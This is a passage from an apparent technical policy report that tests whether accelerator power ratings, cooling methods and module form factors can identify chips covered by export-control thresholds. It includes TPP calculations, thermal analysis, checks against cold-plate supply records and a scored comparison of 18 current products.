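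The voltage supplied to the rack is about to change as well. Nvidia gives a rack of 72 Rubin accelerators a TDP of 227 kilowatts at MaxP. At 54 volts, the rack would need 4,200 amps, and its liquid-cooled busbars can carry up to 5,000. At 800 volts, it would need 284 amps. Nvidia has developed an 800-volt supply. The research firm TrendForce describes it as an option for the current racks and expects wider use from the next version, Rubin Ultra (TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (2026)). A rule that specified 48 to 54 volts at the rack would soon miss some of the most powerful systems. The same rule applied at the module might last longer, depending on where future designs convert the voltage.

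### Testing a wattage threshold

To set a rated wattage above which assemblers must treat every accelerator as covered, a regulator would have to know how much power a chip needs to reach a TPP of 4,800, the level at which the export rule covers any chip.

The MI350P gives one answer. AMD lists a peak of 4,600 teraflops at 4 bits without sparsity:

TPP = 4,600 × 4 = 18,400

The 8-bit and 16-bit figures give the same result. At 600 watts, this is about 31 TPP per watt, so a TPP of 4,800 would take:

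600 × 4,800 ÷ 18,400 ≈ 157 watts

Even this wattage may be too high. AMD lists the same 4,600 teraflops for a 6-bit format, which gives a TPP of 27,600, and the highest TPP across formats is the one that counts. If the 6-bit figure is used, a TPP of 4,800 would take only 104 watts. It would also move the card from below to above the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review of exports to China.

The calculation assumes that a smaller chip would keep the same ratio of performance to power. This would be true if a maker reduced the compute units, memory and links by the same proportion and left the clock and voltage unchanged. But some parts of a card draw power regardless of the chip's size, which would raise the figure above 157 watts. A maker could lower it by running the chip at a lower clock and voltage.

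Repeating the calculation for older and newer accelerators shows how quickly the answer changes. The AMD rows use the 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit result.

| Accelerator | Year | Power rating | Approximate TPP | Power needed for a TPP of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 300 W | 1,920 | 750 W |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 W | 5,000 | 385 W |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 W | 15,800 | 212 W |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 W | 36,000 | 133 W |
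| MI355X | 2025 | 1,400 W | 40,300 | 167 W |
| MI350P | 2026 | 600 W | 18,400 | 157 W |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2,300 W | 140,000 | 79 W |

Between the V100 and Rubin, the power needed for the same TPP fell more than ninefold, halving about every three years. A threshold of 385 watts would have worked well for the A100 in 2020. At Rubin's efficiency, a chip just under that threshold could have a TPP of about 23,000, roughly 1.5 times the H200's.

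The wattage needed to reach a TPP of 4,800 has not fallen steadily enough for a regulator to project it forward. Rubin's lead comes entirely from its 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits it performs 4,000 teraflops, which gives a TPP of 64,000. At that rate, it would need 173 watts to reach 4,800, more than the B200 needs. The accuracy of a schedule that lowered the power threshold by a fixed percentage each year would therefore depend on which number formats makers chose to speed up.

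A high threshold would rarely flag an accelerator that isn't covered, because an accelerator rated above 750 watts with a TPP below 4,800 would be less efficient than the V100 of 2017. But a 750-watt threshold would miss the H100 and H200, which are rated at 700 watts, and every accelerator on a standard PCIe card, since makers treat 600 watts as the limit for those cards.

A wattage threshold low enough to catch every chip the export rule covers would be useless, because staff would have to check nearly every part in the building. The rule can cover a data-center chip with a TPP of only 1,600 if its performance density is high enough. At Rubin's efficiency, such a chip would need about 26 watts, and ordinary laptop processors draw that much.

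Wattage is more useful for checking a claim about a specific part. If a supplier said a new 600-watt accelerator had a TPP of 1,000, that would be 1.7 TPP per watt, about a quarter of the V100's figure. An assembler would have good reason to doubt the claim and ask for the data sheet.

### Power caps and measured draw

An assembler might encounter three different wattages for the same accelerator. The maker sets the rated power, which appears on the data sheet. The owner can often set a lower limit in software, called a power cap. The measured draw changes from moment to moment with the chip's workload. An MI350P could be rated at 600 watts and capped at 450 while drawing 200 under a light load.

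When an accelerator's power approaches its cap, the accelerator lowers its clock speed and usually its voltage, which reduces the power it draws. Under the OAM specification, module suppliers should provide software for this. The specification also reserves two pins through which a server can signal a module to reduce its power in up to three steps, and a third pin for emergencies.

A moderate power cap reduces performance relatively little, because power falls faster than speed. AMD lets owners reduce the MI350P from 600 to 450 watts, a cut of 25 percent, but its brochure gives no performance figures for the lower setting. For work limited by the clock, the switching formula gives a rough estimate of the loss. The card would lose about 9 percent of its speed if the voltage fell in proportion to the clock, since 0.91³ is about 0.75, and the full 25 percent if the voltage could not fall at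 all.

Nvidia has published measurements for whole racks, made while developing software that shifts unused power between accelerators. In its inference tests, the power set aside for a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators fell from 125 to 90 kilowatts (28 percent) without reducing the amount of work done. For a rack of 72 Rubins, it fell from 136 to 101 kilowatts (26 percent). These cuts do not show what a single chip would lose under a fixed cap, because the software kept moving power to wherever it was needed. They also apply only to inference, and Nvidia warns in its documentation that training leaves less power to spare.

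Capping a chip's power does not change whether it is covered. TPP depends on the peak performance the maker claims, so an MI350P limited to 450 watts has the same TPP as one running at 600. If a rule relied on the configured limit, an exporter could bring a card below the threshold by changing a setting, and the buyer could change it back after delivery. The rated maximum is safer to use, though a maker could still sell the same chip with a lower rating. Nvidia already rates the B200 lower on a module than on a superchip board.

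Measured draw is the hardest of the three to use, because data center planners assume that most accelerators will run below their ratings. Nvidia's product page for the Rubin rack describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 accelerators and power-sharing software. That leaves 2,500 watts per accelerator for everything on the site, including cooling, processors and networking. If all the racks drew their full TDP of 227 kilowatts at once, they would need about 126 megawatts, excluding cooling.

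A power reading also depends on where the meter is. The OAM specification recommends that a module's own power sensors be accurate to within 2 percent, a small error compared with the effect of the workload. A meter outside a Rubin rack measures the accelerators less directly. Capacitors in the rack smooth out sudden changes in power draw, storing 400 joules per accelerator, enough to run one at 2,300 watts for about a sixth of a second. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that this smoothing lowers a rack's peak power by 13 percent during the training of a language model. The rack can also move power between its accelerators, processors and network switches, so an outside meter does not measure how much the accelerators are using.

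A sustained reading at the module still gives a minimum for its power rating. A module that draws 900 watts for several minutes is probably rated for at least about 900 watts. One that draws 200 watts could be a small accelerator at full load or a large one that is capped or nearly idle. An inspector would need to know the workload and the settings to tell which.

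## Cooling: air, cold plates and where liquid becomes necessary

An inspector can examine a chip's cooler with the server switched off. A bigger cooler suggests a higher power rating, but liquid cooling doesn't reliably indicate the most powerful chips, because makers sell several accelerators of 1,000 watts or more with air cooling, and some offer the same chip with either air or liquid cooling.

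### The path of the heat

Heat from the transistors passes through the silicon die, then through a thermal interface material, and into a heat sink or a cold plate. The thermal interface material is a thin layer of paste or similar filler that closes tiny gaps between surfaces. Heat sinks and cold plates are both metal blocks, but a heat sink has fins that give off heat to air from the server's fans, while a cold plate has internal channels that carry liquid. Some packages also have a metal lid, or heat spreader, between the die and the cooler.

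Every stage of this path resists the flow of heat. Engineers express the resistance in degrees Celsius per watt, and the resistances along the path add up:

temperature rise = power × thermal resistance

If 600 watts of heat flow through a total thermal resistance of 0.05 °C per watt, the chip runs 30 °C hotter than the air or liquid that cools it. At 1,200 watts, it would run 60 °C hotter. A chip that draws twice the power therefore needs half the thermal resistance, unless the air or liquid arrives colder or the chip can safely run hotter.

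The thin layer of interface material can account for up to half of the total thermal resistance, according to the Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*. Typical values are 0.1 to 0.2 °C·cm² per watt, and dividing by the die area gives the layer's resistance in °C per watt. In the H200, which has an 8.14 cm² die and is rated at 700 watts, the layer would add 9 to 17 °C if all the heat came from that die.

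### The 600-watt guideline for air

Air warms as it absorbs heat, so a server needs a certain airflow for every watt. The Open Compute Project recommends that an OAM need no more than 0.158 cubic feet of air per minute per watt, to stay within what a typical data center can supply and remove. At that ratio, the air warms by 20 °F (about 11 °C), and a 600-watt module would use 95 cubic feet (2,700 liters) a minute.

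In a server with eight modules, some sit behind others and receive air that is already warm. The OAM specification allows for room air of up to 35 °C and air of up to 48 °C at the module. If the surface of the package has to stay below 80 °C, that leaves a margin of 32 °C. The thermal resistance between the package and the air can then be at most 0.053 °C per watt at 600 watts, 0.032 at 1,000 watts and 0.023 at 1,400 watts. Taller fins and faster fans lower the resistance, but beyond a certain size and speed, further increases make little difference.

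The specification gives about 600 watts per module as the limit for air cooling in a typical eight-module server. Above that, it recommends liquid or another advanced cooling method so that the module can still run in the hottest conditions allowed. The limit varies with the size of the die, how heat is spread across it and the temperature the chip can tolerate. The reference heat sink is also a 4U version (one U is about 44 millimeters of rack height). A server maker can build a taller server or require cooler air, so 600 watts is a guideline for one kind of design, not a physical limit.

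Several air-cooled products exceed the guideline. AMD rates the MI350X, an OAM, at 1,000 watts and lists its cooling as passive, meaning its heat sink has no fan of its own. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) includes an 8U air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators at 1,100 watts each. The highest power per module is in a 10U air-cooled server that Supermicro (2025) was already shipping in November of that year, with eight MI355X modules at 1,400 watts each, more than twice the guideline.

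Statements about cooling can go out of date quickly, as happened with the MI355X. AMD's May 2025 data sheet mentioned an air-cooled option but presented liquid cooling as the way to reach 1,400 watts. Six months later, Supermicro was running the MI355X at 1,400 watts with air cooling.

Air cooling at these power levels takes up a lot of space. Supermicro's liquid-cooled B300 server is 4U high, half the height of the air-cooled one, and the company's standard rack holds 64 accelerators with liquid cooling and 32 with air. At the recommended ratio of airflow to power, eight MI355X modules would need about 50,000 liters of air a minute.

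### How much heat the liquid carries

In a liquid-cooled rack, a coolant distribution unit pumps liquid into a manifold, a vertical pipe with an outlet for each server. Quick couplings connect the servers to the manifold and let a technician remove a server without draining the system. The liquid passes through the cold plates and returns to the unit, which usually transfers the heat to the building's water supply. If the building has no suitable supply, a unit beside the rack can blow the heat into the room instead.

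The Open Compute Project gives a best-case thermal resistance of 0.02 °C per watt for its reference cold plate, measured from the package surface to the incoming liquid. At that resistance, the surface would be 20 °C hotter than the incoming liquid at 1,000 watts and 28 °C hotter at 1,400 watts. AMD allows liquid of up to 43 °C for the 1,400-watt MI355X, which would put the surface at about 71 °C. This estimate is optimistic because the best case assumes an ideal chip layout and a very good interface layer.

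Rubin probably needs a better path for heat than this reference design provides. At 2,300 watts, the same plate would leave the package 46 °C hotter than the incoming liquid. Nvidia allows the liquid to enter at 45 °C, so the package could reach 91 °C. According to TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling Becomes Standard for High-End AI Infrastructure* (2026), Nvidia had planned a two-piece heat spreader to improve Rubin's cooling but is using a single piece for now because of problems such as substrate warping.

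The liquid itself also warms up on its way through the plate:

temperature rise of the liquid = power ÷ (flow × heat capacity)

AMD specifies a mixture of water and propylene glycol called PG-25, and recommends a flow of 2.1 liters a minute (0.035 liters a second) for each MI355X. It takes about 4,000 joules to warm a liter of this mixture by 1 °C:

1,400 ÷ (0.035 × 4,000) = 10 °C

The fans would have to move about 6,300 liters a minute, roughly 3,000 times the volume, to remove the same heat at the recommended ratio for air.

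Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* gives nearly the same temperature rise for Rubin, whose coolant enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at roughly 55 °C. At that rise, one Rubin at 2,300 watts needs about 3.5 liters a minute, and a 227-kilowatt rack needs about 340. An assembler can also use the flow rate and temperature rise in an unfamiliar module's cooling instructions to estimate its power, even if the maker has not published the wattage.

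### Products that require liquid

Liquid becomes hard to avoid when many accelerators share one rack. Lenovo lists a TDP of 135 kilowatts for its GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 B300 accelerators. At 0.158 cubic feet per minute per watt, air cooling would take about 10 cubic meters of air per second. Even if the whole front of the rack were open, the air would have to flow through it at about 27 kilometers an hour. Liquid removes about 90 percent of this rack's heat, and fans cool the drives and some other parts.

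The B300 needs liquid in that rack but not in Supermicro's 8U server. For the newest accelerators, makers offer only liquid:

| Accelerator | Power rating | Cooling offered for the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| MI350P | 600 W | Air |
| MI350X | 1,000 W | Air |
| B300 on an eight-module baseboard | 1,100 W | Air or liquid |
| MI355X | 1,400 W | Air or liquid |
| MI455X | About 1,700 W (analysts' estimate) | Liquid |
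| Rubin | 2,300 W | Liquid |

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, is cooled entirely by liquid and has no fans. Nvidia describes Rubin as its first generation cooled this way, but not every Rubin server is. ASUS sells the eight-module version, HGX Rubin NVL8, in a 2U server cooled entirely by liquid and in a 3U hybrid, where liquid cools the accelerators and air cools only the two Intel processors. AMD lists direct liquid cooling as the only option for the MI455X.

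These products require liquid in the sense that their makers don't offer air-cooled versions. Given the history of the MI355X, this may not be permanent, though an air-cooled Rubin would be a much larger step. At 2,300 watts and with the 32 °C margin assumed above, Rubin's heat sink would need a thermal resistance of 0.014 °C per watt, which is lower than the best case for the reference cold plate.

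In August 2026, TrendForce forecast that 53 percent of AI chips would have liquid cooling that year, up from about 33 percent in 2025, and that the share would approach 60 percent in 2027. TrendForce's *Liquid Cooling to Scale in AI Data Centers* (2025) put the share in AI data centers at 14 percent for 2024. The 2026 figure is a share of chips, so a rack with 72 accelerators counts nine times as much as a server with eight. The Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES estimated that the share of servers with liquid cooling could pass 50 percent in 2026. The share varies widely by company, and TrendForce puts it above 80 percent for Google's AI servers.

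If an assembler treated only liquid-cooled chips as covered, many of the remaining 47 percent could be false negatives. Current examples are the air-cooled B300, MI350X and MI350P. The MI350P has a TPP of at least 18,400, but Supermicro fits up to ten of these cards in a standard air-cooled server, so the cooling would not indicate a covered chip. Liquid cooling does currently identify Rubin and the MI455X, but an assembler could also recognize either of them by its board.

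### Cold plates without accelerators

General-purpose CPUs use cold plates too. Supermicro sells air-cooled and liquid-cooled racks of Nvidia's Vera CPU. The air-cooled rack holds up to 64 CPUs and the liquid-cooled rack up to 256. The intended uses include scientific simulation and AI agents, which need CPUs to run code. Supermicro says the liquid-cooled rack can also run supercomputer programs that have not been adapted for accelerators.

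From outside, this CPU rack could easily be mistaken for an AI rack. Nvidia builds both it and the Vera Rubin NVL72 on the MGX rack design, so both have manifolds and couplings. Nvidia points out that Rubin servers have sealed front panels, whereas air-cooled servers have perforated ones. But a sealed panel shows only that a server doesn't need cooling air, and a CPU server cooled entirely by liquid wouldn't need it either.

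Some gaming cards also have liquid coolers. In the usual design, a small pump circulates liquid between a plate on the chip and a radiator with its own fans. PC enthusiasts also replace a card's fans with a plate and connect it to a loop that cools the whole computer. Makers typically sell the same chip on cards with ordinary fans, so the cooler doesn't indicate the chip's TPP. An assembler can recognize the usual gaming design by its radiator, since a data-center cold plate relies on a pump and heat exchanger elsewhere.

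A cold plate from an AI server may not belong to an accelerator. In Lenovo's GB300 rack, the CPUs, network adapters and switch chips have cold plates too. According to TrendForce, the Rubin generation also has them on busbars, power boards and optical transceivers.

### Who chooses the cooler

The server maker often decides how to cool an accelerator. AMD supplies the liquid-cooled version of the MI355X with exposed dies, and the server maker installs a cold plate from one of two AMD-approved suppliers. Lenovo's parts list for the GB300 rack shows the cold-plate assembly and the accelerator board as separate items. The list describes the network board as "Partner Cooled", and the letters "PC" after the accelerator board's name probably mean the same.

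The OAM specification calls for a main heat sink that technicians can replace in the field. A company could therefore receive an air-cooled module, fit a cold plate and ship it in a liquid-cooled server without changing the chip. It could also do the reverse, provided the new heat sink could handle the power. The cooler is good evidence of how densely the maker packed the server and what kind of building it is for, but weaker evidence about the chip, because the chip's TPP is the same under either cooler.

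Makers sometimes choose different chip settings for different cooling. The MI350X and MI355X have the same number of compute units and the same memory, but the MI355X runs at a higher clock speed and uses 40 percent more power. By AMD's 8-bit figures, it has a TPP of about 40,300, compared with 36,800 for the MI350X. Both are far above the export rule's threshold, so an assembler would gain nothing from telling them apart by their coolers.

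An assembler fitting a cooler has information that a later inspector lacks. Exposed dies are fragile, so the assembler has to ask the supplier how much pressure they can take. The Open Compute Project gives a range of 20 to 60 pounds per square inch for modules without lids. It also expects suppliers to provide processor and memory temperature limits for each product model. An assembler that receives modules without this documentation has reason to question where they came from.

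The assembler can also measure the exposed dies before the cold plate covers them, which helps in estimating performance density. The estimate may be too high if the chip has stacked logic dies, because only the top layer is visible and the rule counts the area of every layer.

A few servers use immersion cooling, in which the whole server sits in a tank of non-conductive liquid instead of relying on fans or cold plates. The OAM specification lists possible performance benefits, along with open questions about materials, signal quality, reliability and repair. A tank can cool any electronics that tolerate the liquid, so immersion reveals even less about a chip than a cold plate does.

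### Checking declared numbers against orders for cooling parts

If a company has to declare how many accelerators it assembles or operates, a regulator could check the declaration against the company's orders for cooling parts, which come from different suppliers than the chips do. How well this works depends on which part the regulator counts.

Coolant distribution units are a poor choice for simple counting, because they come in very different sizes. Four of Supermicro's recommended designs illustrate the problem:

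| Design | Accelerators | Coolant units | Accelerators per unit | Cooling capacity per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack of eight 4U B300 servers | 64 | One, 250 kW | 64 | 3.9 kW |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | One, 250 kW | 72 | 3.5 kW |
| GB200 NVL4 rack | 104 | One, 250 kW | 104 | 2.4 kW |
| Eight racks of compact B300 servers | 1,152 | Two, 1.8 MW | 576 | 3.1 kW |

The number of accelerators per coolant unit varies ninefold, but the cooling capacity per accelerator varies by a factor of only 1.6, so a regulator should add up kilowatts rather than count units. If a site bought 18 megawatts of coolant units, these ratios would suggest between 4,600 and 7,500 accelerators. That range is narrow enough to cast doubt on a declaration of 1,000 accelerators, but too wide to distinguish 5,000 from 7,000.

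Spare capacity and CPU racks widen the range further. For a planned installation of 1,152 Rubin accelerators, Supermicro specifies its 1.8-megawatt units in a "2+1" arrangement, with the third on standby in case one fails. An operator could also explain a large order by pointing to racks of liquid-cooled CPUs, so an inspector would have to check that the racks exist.

Quick couplings are even less useful for identifying accelerators. Nvidia designed its fully liquid-cooled servers so that a single inlet and outlet serve several chips. A server with four accelerators could therefore have the same pair of couplings as one with only CPUs.

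Counting cold plates comes closest to counting chips, as long as the regulator knows which chip each plate fits. The GB300 rack has 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs. If each has its own plate, counting every plate as an accelerator would overestimate the number of accelerators by half, even before including plates for network and switch chips. But Lenovo's parts list has one cold-plate assembly per compute tray, and each tray holds four accelerators. An order for 1,800 of these assemblies would therefore serve 7,200 accelerators, or 100 racks.

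Replacement parts should explain only a small difference between the number of cold plates a company orders and the number of modules it declares. The Open Compute Project recommends that fewer than 0.3 percent of OAM cold plates fail in a year. If a company ordered 10,000 plates for a particular module and declared 8,000 modules, failures at that rate would account for only about 24 of the 2,000 extra plates each year. Unused stock or a delayed chip delivery could explain the rest, so the regulator would have to ask for inventory records before concluding that the company had hidden anything.

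Comparing cold-plate purchases with declared accelerators would work best for Rubin and the MI455X, which all currently need cold plates. With the B300 and MI355X, a company could hide liquid-cooled accelerators among air-cooled ones by claiming that the extra plates were for a later order. It could also put undeclared chips in air-cooled servers, which need no plates.

A regulator would also need the suppliers' cooperation. TrendForce names Cooler Master, AVC, Boyd and Auras as major makers of cold plates. It expected AVC to begin shipping plates for Vera Rubin in the third quarter of 2026. According to DIGITIMES, Taiwanese companies dominate the supply of cold plates, manifolds and coolant units, so a reporting scheme would depend heavily on Taiwan.

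The market is becoming less concentrated, however. DIGITIMES's *展會觀察：COMPUTEX 2026 AI解熱需求持續爆發 液冷供應鏈進入規格整合* (2026) reports that many companies exhibited cold plates, couplings and coolant units at that year's COMPUTEX trade show in Taipei, and that the business was no longer limited to a few server and cooling specialists. TrendForce's *AI Infra Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that price pressure on standard GPU cold plates has also led established suppliers to expand into plates for custom chips and networking equipment. It will therefore become harder to infer anything about accelerators from a supplier's total sales, and a regulator would need its sales by part number.

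Rubin's heat spreader has a much narrower supply chain, with the Taiwanese company Jentech as the only supplier, according to TrendForce. Each finished package needs one spreader, so the number Jentech delivers is an approximate upper limit on the number of Rubin packages. Jentech's records could help a regulator check Nvidia's total production, but they would not show which server maker received the chips, because the spreader is already part of the package when it reaches the server maker.

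## The three markers tested on current products

Each marker misses some covered chips, but another marker might catch them. Scoring all three on the same 18 products gives an idea of how often that happens. This is a constructed test, so its error rates depend on the products chosen. The list deliberately includes awkward cases, such as accelerators on PCIe cards and a module with a weak chip, and weights every product equally regardless of sales.

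### The 18 products

Most of the figures below come from the chips' makers. If a wattage comes from someone else, the table gives the type of source in brackets. TPP values are for dense arithmetic, and the AMD rows again use the 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit results.

| Product | Form | Rated power | Cooling | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | SXM module | 700 W | Air or liquid | 15,800 |
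| H100 PCIe | PCIe card | 350 W | Air | 12,100 |
| H20 | SXM module | 400 W (trade press) | Not published | 2,370 |
| H200 NVL | PCIe card | 600 W | Air | 13,400 |
| B200 | SXM module | 1,000 W (server maker) | Air or liquid | 36,000 |
| B300 | SXM module | 1,100 W (server maker) | Air or liquid | 54,000 |
| Rubin | SXM module | 2,300 W (server makers) | Liquid | 140,000 |
| MI350X | OAM | 1,000 W | Air | 36,800 |
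| MI355X | OAM | 1,400 W | Air or liquid | 40,300 |
| MI350P | PCIe card | 600 W | Air | 18,400 |
| MI455X | EAM | 1,700 W (analysts) | Liquid | 161,000 |
| Gaudi 3 module | OAM | 900 W | Air or liquid | 26,800 |
| Gaudi 3 card | PCIe card | 600 W | Air | 26,800 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | PCIe card | 600 W | Air | 8,000 |
| L40S | PCIe card | 350 W | Air | 5,900 |
| RTX 4090 | PCIe card | 450 W | Air | 5,300 |
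| RTX 5090 | PCIe card | 575 W | Air | 6,700 |
| Vera CPU | Server CPU board | Under 1,000 W (assumed) | Air or liquid | Under 4,800 (assumed) |

Makers report performance differently, so several rows needed their own conversion. Nvidia lists 16-bit rates of 1,513 teraflops for the H100 PCIe and, in its *H200 GPU Datasheet* (2024), 1,671 teraflops for the H200 NVL. The rates for both data-center cards assume sparsity and have to be halved.

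The B300 has a TPP of 54,000, based on its 4-bit rate. By Nvidia's figures, eight of these modules reach 108 petaflops at 4 bits without sparsity. That is 13,500 teraflops each, and 13,500 × 4 = 54,000. The 8-bit and 16-bit rates give only 36,000, the same as for the B200, but TPP is the highest result across number formats.

For Gaudi 3, the 16-bit rate gives the highest TPP. Intel (2025) lists 1,678 teraflops at both 8 and 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 13,400 at 8 bits and 26,800 at 16 bits. Checking only the 8-bit figure is enough for most chips, but an assembler who did so for Gaudi 3 would get half the correct value.

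Nvidia rates its gaming cards in AI TOPS. Its *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 3,352 without stating the number format. On Nvidia's page for a related workstation card, a footnote defines AI TOPS as 4-bit operations with sparsity. If the same applies to the RTX 5090, its TPP is 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 ≈ 6,700. Treating the figure as dense 8-bit operations would give 26,800, which is four times too high. The L40S and RTX 4090 don't support 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, so their rows use Nvidia's 8-bit rates with sparsity, 1,466 and 1,321 trillion operations per second.

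The H20 is the hardest to look up. When a prospective buyer asked for an official data sheet on Nvidia's developer forum, the reply was to contact the sales team (12150073, *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*). Its figures in the table come from the technology news site TweakTown. For the Vera CPU, Nvidia's HGX page lists core count and memory but not wattage or matrix performance, so the table's values for those two are assumptions based on typical general-purpose processors.

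### Scoring four rules

The test covers four rules for flagging a product:

- the module rule, which flags an accelerator on a special module or soldered to a custom board
- the 1,000-watt rule, which flags a rated power of 1,000 watts or more
- the liquid rule, which flags a chip that its maker offers only with liquid cooling
- the combined rule, which flags a product if any of the other three does.

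Two standards determine whether a flag is correct. Under the performance standard, a product should be flagged if its TPP is at least 4,800, and 16 of the 18 products meet this threshold. Under the market standard, a product should be flagged if it is an AI accelerator that its maker sells for data centers, and 15 products qualify. Data centers buy the Vera CPU, but it fails the market standard because it is not an accelerator.

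| Rule | Products flagged | Missed, performance standard (of 16) | Wrongly flagged, performance standard (of 2) | Missed, market standard (of 15) | Wrongly flagged, market standard (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 1,000-watt | 6 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Liquid | 2 | 14 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Combined | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The combined rule does no better than the module rule, because every product that reaches 1,000 watts or requires liquid cooling is also on a special module. The combined rule could do better if makers release PCIe cards that draw nearly 1 kilowatt, as the engineers behind OAM expect, but its wattage threshold would then have to be slightly lower.

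The list tests for false negatives much better than for false positives, because 16 of its 18 products are covered. A rule that flagged everything would make only two mistakes, both false positives, which is fewer than any of the four rules makes. The results also depend on which products are listed. Adding the P100 and V100 modules would give the module rule two more false positives. Adding Nvidia's smaller gaming cards, the RTX 5080 and RTX 5070, would make all four rules look more accurate, because both cards are below 4,800 and none of the rules flags them, but the rules would not catch any more covered chips.

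The 1,000-watt rule catches the B200 and MI350X only because it includes products rated at exactly 1,000 watts. If it required more than 1,000 watts, it would miss 12 of the 16 covered products instead of 10. The MI455X counts as flagged only because of an analysts' estimate, since AMD lists no wattage on its product page.

Intel has published two different power ratings for the liquid-cooled Gaudi 3. *Intel Gaudi 3 AI Accelerator* (Kaplan, 2024), a presentation by one of the chip's architects, gives 900 watts for the module with air cooling and 1,200 with liquid cooling. Intel's technical paper of March 2025 gives 900 watts for both. The 1,000-watt rule would therefore have flagged the liquid-cooled module in 2024 but not in 2025. The stated 16-bit peak also fell, from 1,835 to 1,678 teraflops, but this is still more than five times what a chip needs for a TPP of 4,800.

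The liquid-cooling rule depends on what "required" means. The test doesn't count the B200 and B300 as requiring liquid because they need it only in the 72-accelerator racks. A looser rule that flagged any product sold with a cold plate would catch five more accelerators: the H100 SXM, B200, B300, MI355X and Gaudi 3 module. It would also wrongly flag the Vera CPU.

The Gaudi 3 and Nvidia rows also show the same chip in different forms. Intel lists identical peak rates for the Gaudi 3 module and card, even though the card is rated 300 watts lower. The module rule covers the module but not the card, although their TPP is the same. Nvidia lists the same arithmetic rates for the H100 NVL card, rated at 350 to 400 watts, and the 600-watt H200 NVL card. One card's power rating can therefore be at least 50% higher than that of another card with the same TPP.

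### Where performance and market disagree

The module rule makes nine errors by the performance standard and six by the market standard. The RTX 4090, the RTX 5090 and the H20 account for the difference.

The two RTX cards are consumer products that exceed the computing power threshold for covered chips, the RTX 4090 by about 10 percent and the RTX 5090 by about 40 percent. Both have fans and display outputs and fit in a desktop computer, so all four rules correctly classify them as consumer hardware but fail to identify them as covered chips.

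Some of these consumer and data-center products differ mostly in the card around the chip. The RTX 4090 and L40S use the same die design, and so do the RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000. In each pair, the data-center card has a somewhat higher TPP because Nvidia configures the chip differently. A regulator worried only about computing power would have little reason to treat the cards in a pair differently, but the export rule does so for license exceptions.

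The H20, by contrast, is a data-center accelerator with too little computing power to be covered. Nvidia designed it for China after the October 2023 rules. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), it delivers 296 teraflops, has a performance density of 2.9 and works in an eight-module HGX system. If the 296 teraflops is an 8-bit rate, the H20's TPP is 2,368.

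The H20 also falls just outside the lower limits for data-center chips. At its TPP, the minimum density is 3.2, slightly above the H20's. The minimum drops to 1.6 at 2,400 TPP and above, so the H20 would have been covered if its performance were 1.4 percent higher.

An inspector could not see any of this from the outside. The H20 is on the same kind of module as the H100, with the same 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. It has 96 gigabytes of memory with 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 SXM. It is much weaker only in arithmetic performance, at about 15 percent of the H100's. Its 400-watt power rating is lower than the H100's, which is a hint, but the A100 module has the same rating and is covered.

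Whether flagging the H20 is a mistake depends on the rule being applied. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the research institute estimates chip sales, exports of the H20 to China were legal from about February 2024 until the US government banned them in April 2025. The chip was still below the limits in entry 3A090, so the ban did not follow from them. An assembler who flagged every module would have been wrong about the H20 before the ban and right after it, although the hardware was the same.

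### The MI350P, which all three markers miss

The four rules fail most clearly on AMD's MI350P, announced in May 2026. It is a dual-slot, air-cooled PCIe card rated at 600 watts, so none of them flags it. Its TPP of about 18,400 is nearly four times the threshold and higher than the H200's. The heat sink hides its 144 gigabytes of HBM3E, the type of high-bandwidth memory that AMD also uses on its current modules.

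ServeTheHome's *AMD Intros Instinct MI350P Accelerator* explains how AMD got so much performance onto a card. The MI350X module has two base dies, each with four compute dies stacked on top. For the card, AMD built a smaller package with one base die and four compute dies, which runs at the same peak clock as the MI350X. AMD makes this package specifically for the card, rather than using defective MI350X chips with some parts switched off, as ServeTheHome had expected.

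AMD also publishes "delivered" performance figures, which are lower than the peak because the card is limited to 600 watts. StorageReview's *AMD Instinct MI350P* lists 1,529 teraflops delivered at 8 bits, compared with a peak of 2,300. The export rule uses the peak, but even the delivered rate would give a TPP of 12,200, about two and a half times the threshold.

A server full of these cards is just as inconspicuous. StorageReview names the Dell PowerEdge XE7740 and the HPE ProLiant DL380a Gen12 as obvious hosts, both air-cooled servers that hold eight dual-slot cards. Eight MI350Ps have a combined TPP of about 147,000, compared with 127,000 for a baseboard with eight H100 modules. An inspector looking for special modules, kilowatt accelerators or cold plates would identify the H100 server by its modules but miss the MI350P server, even though its TPP is higher.

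The MI350P is at a disadvantage for training large models because it lacks direct links between cards. The cards can communicate only through their PCIe slots, at up to 128 gigabytes per second in both directions combined. Each of the MI355X's seven links has a peak of 153 gigabytes per second, according to AMD. ServeTheHome concludes that eight MI350P cards are better suited to running eight separate models than one large one. If a rule is meant to limit training, missing an MI350P therefore matters less than missing a module with the same TPP. The links make little difference when running models that fit on one card, and they don't affect TPP.

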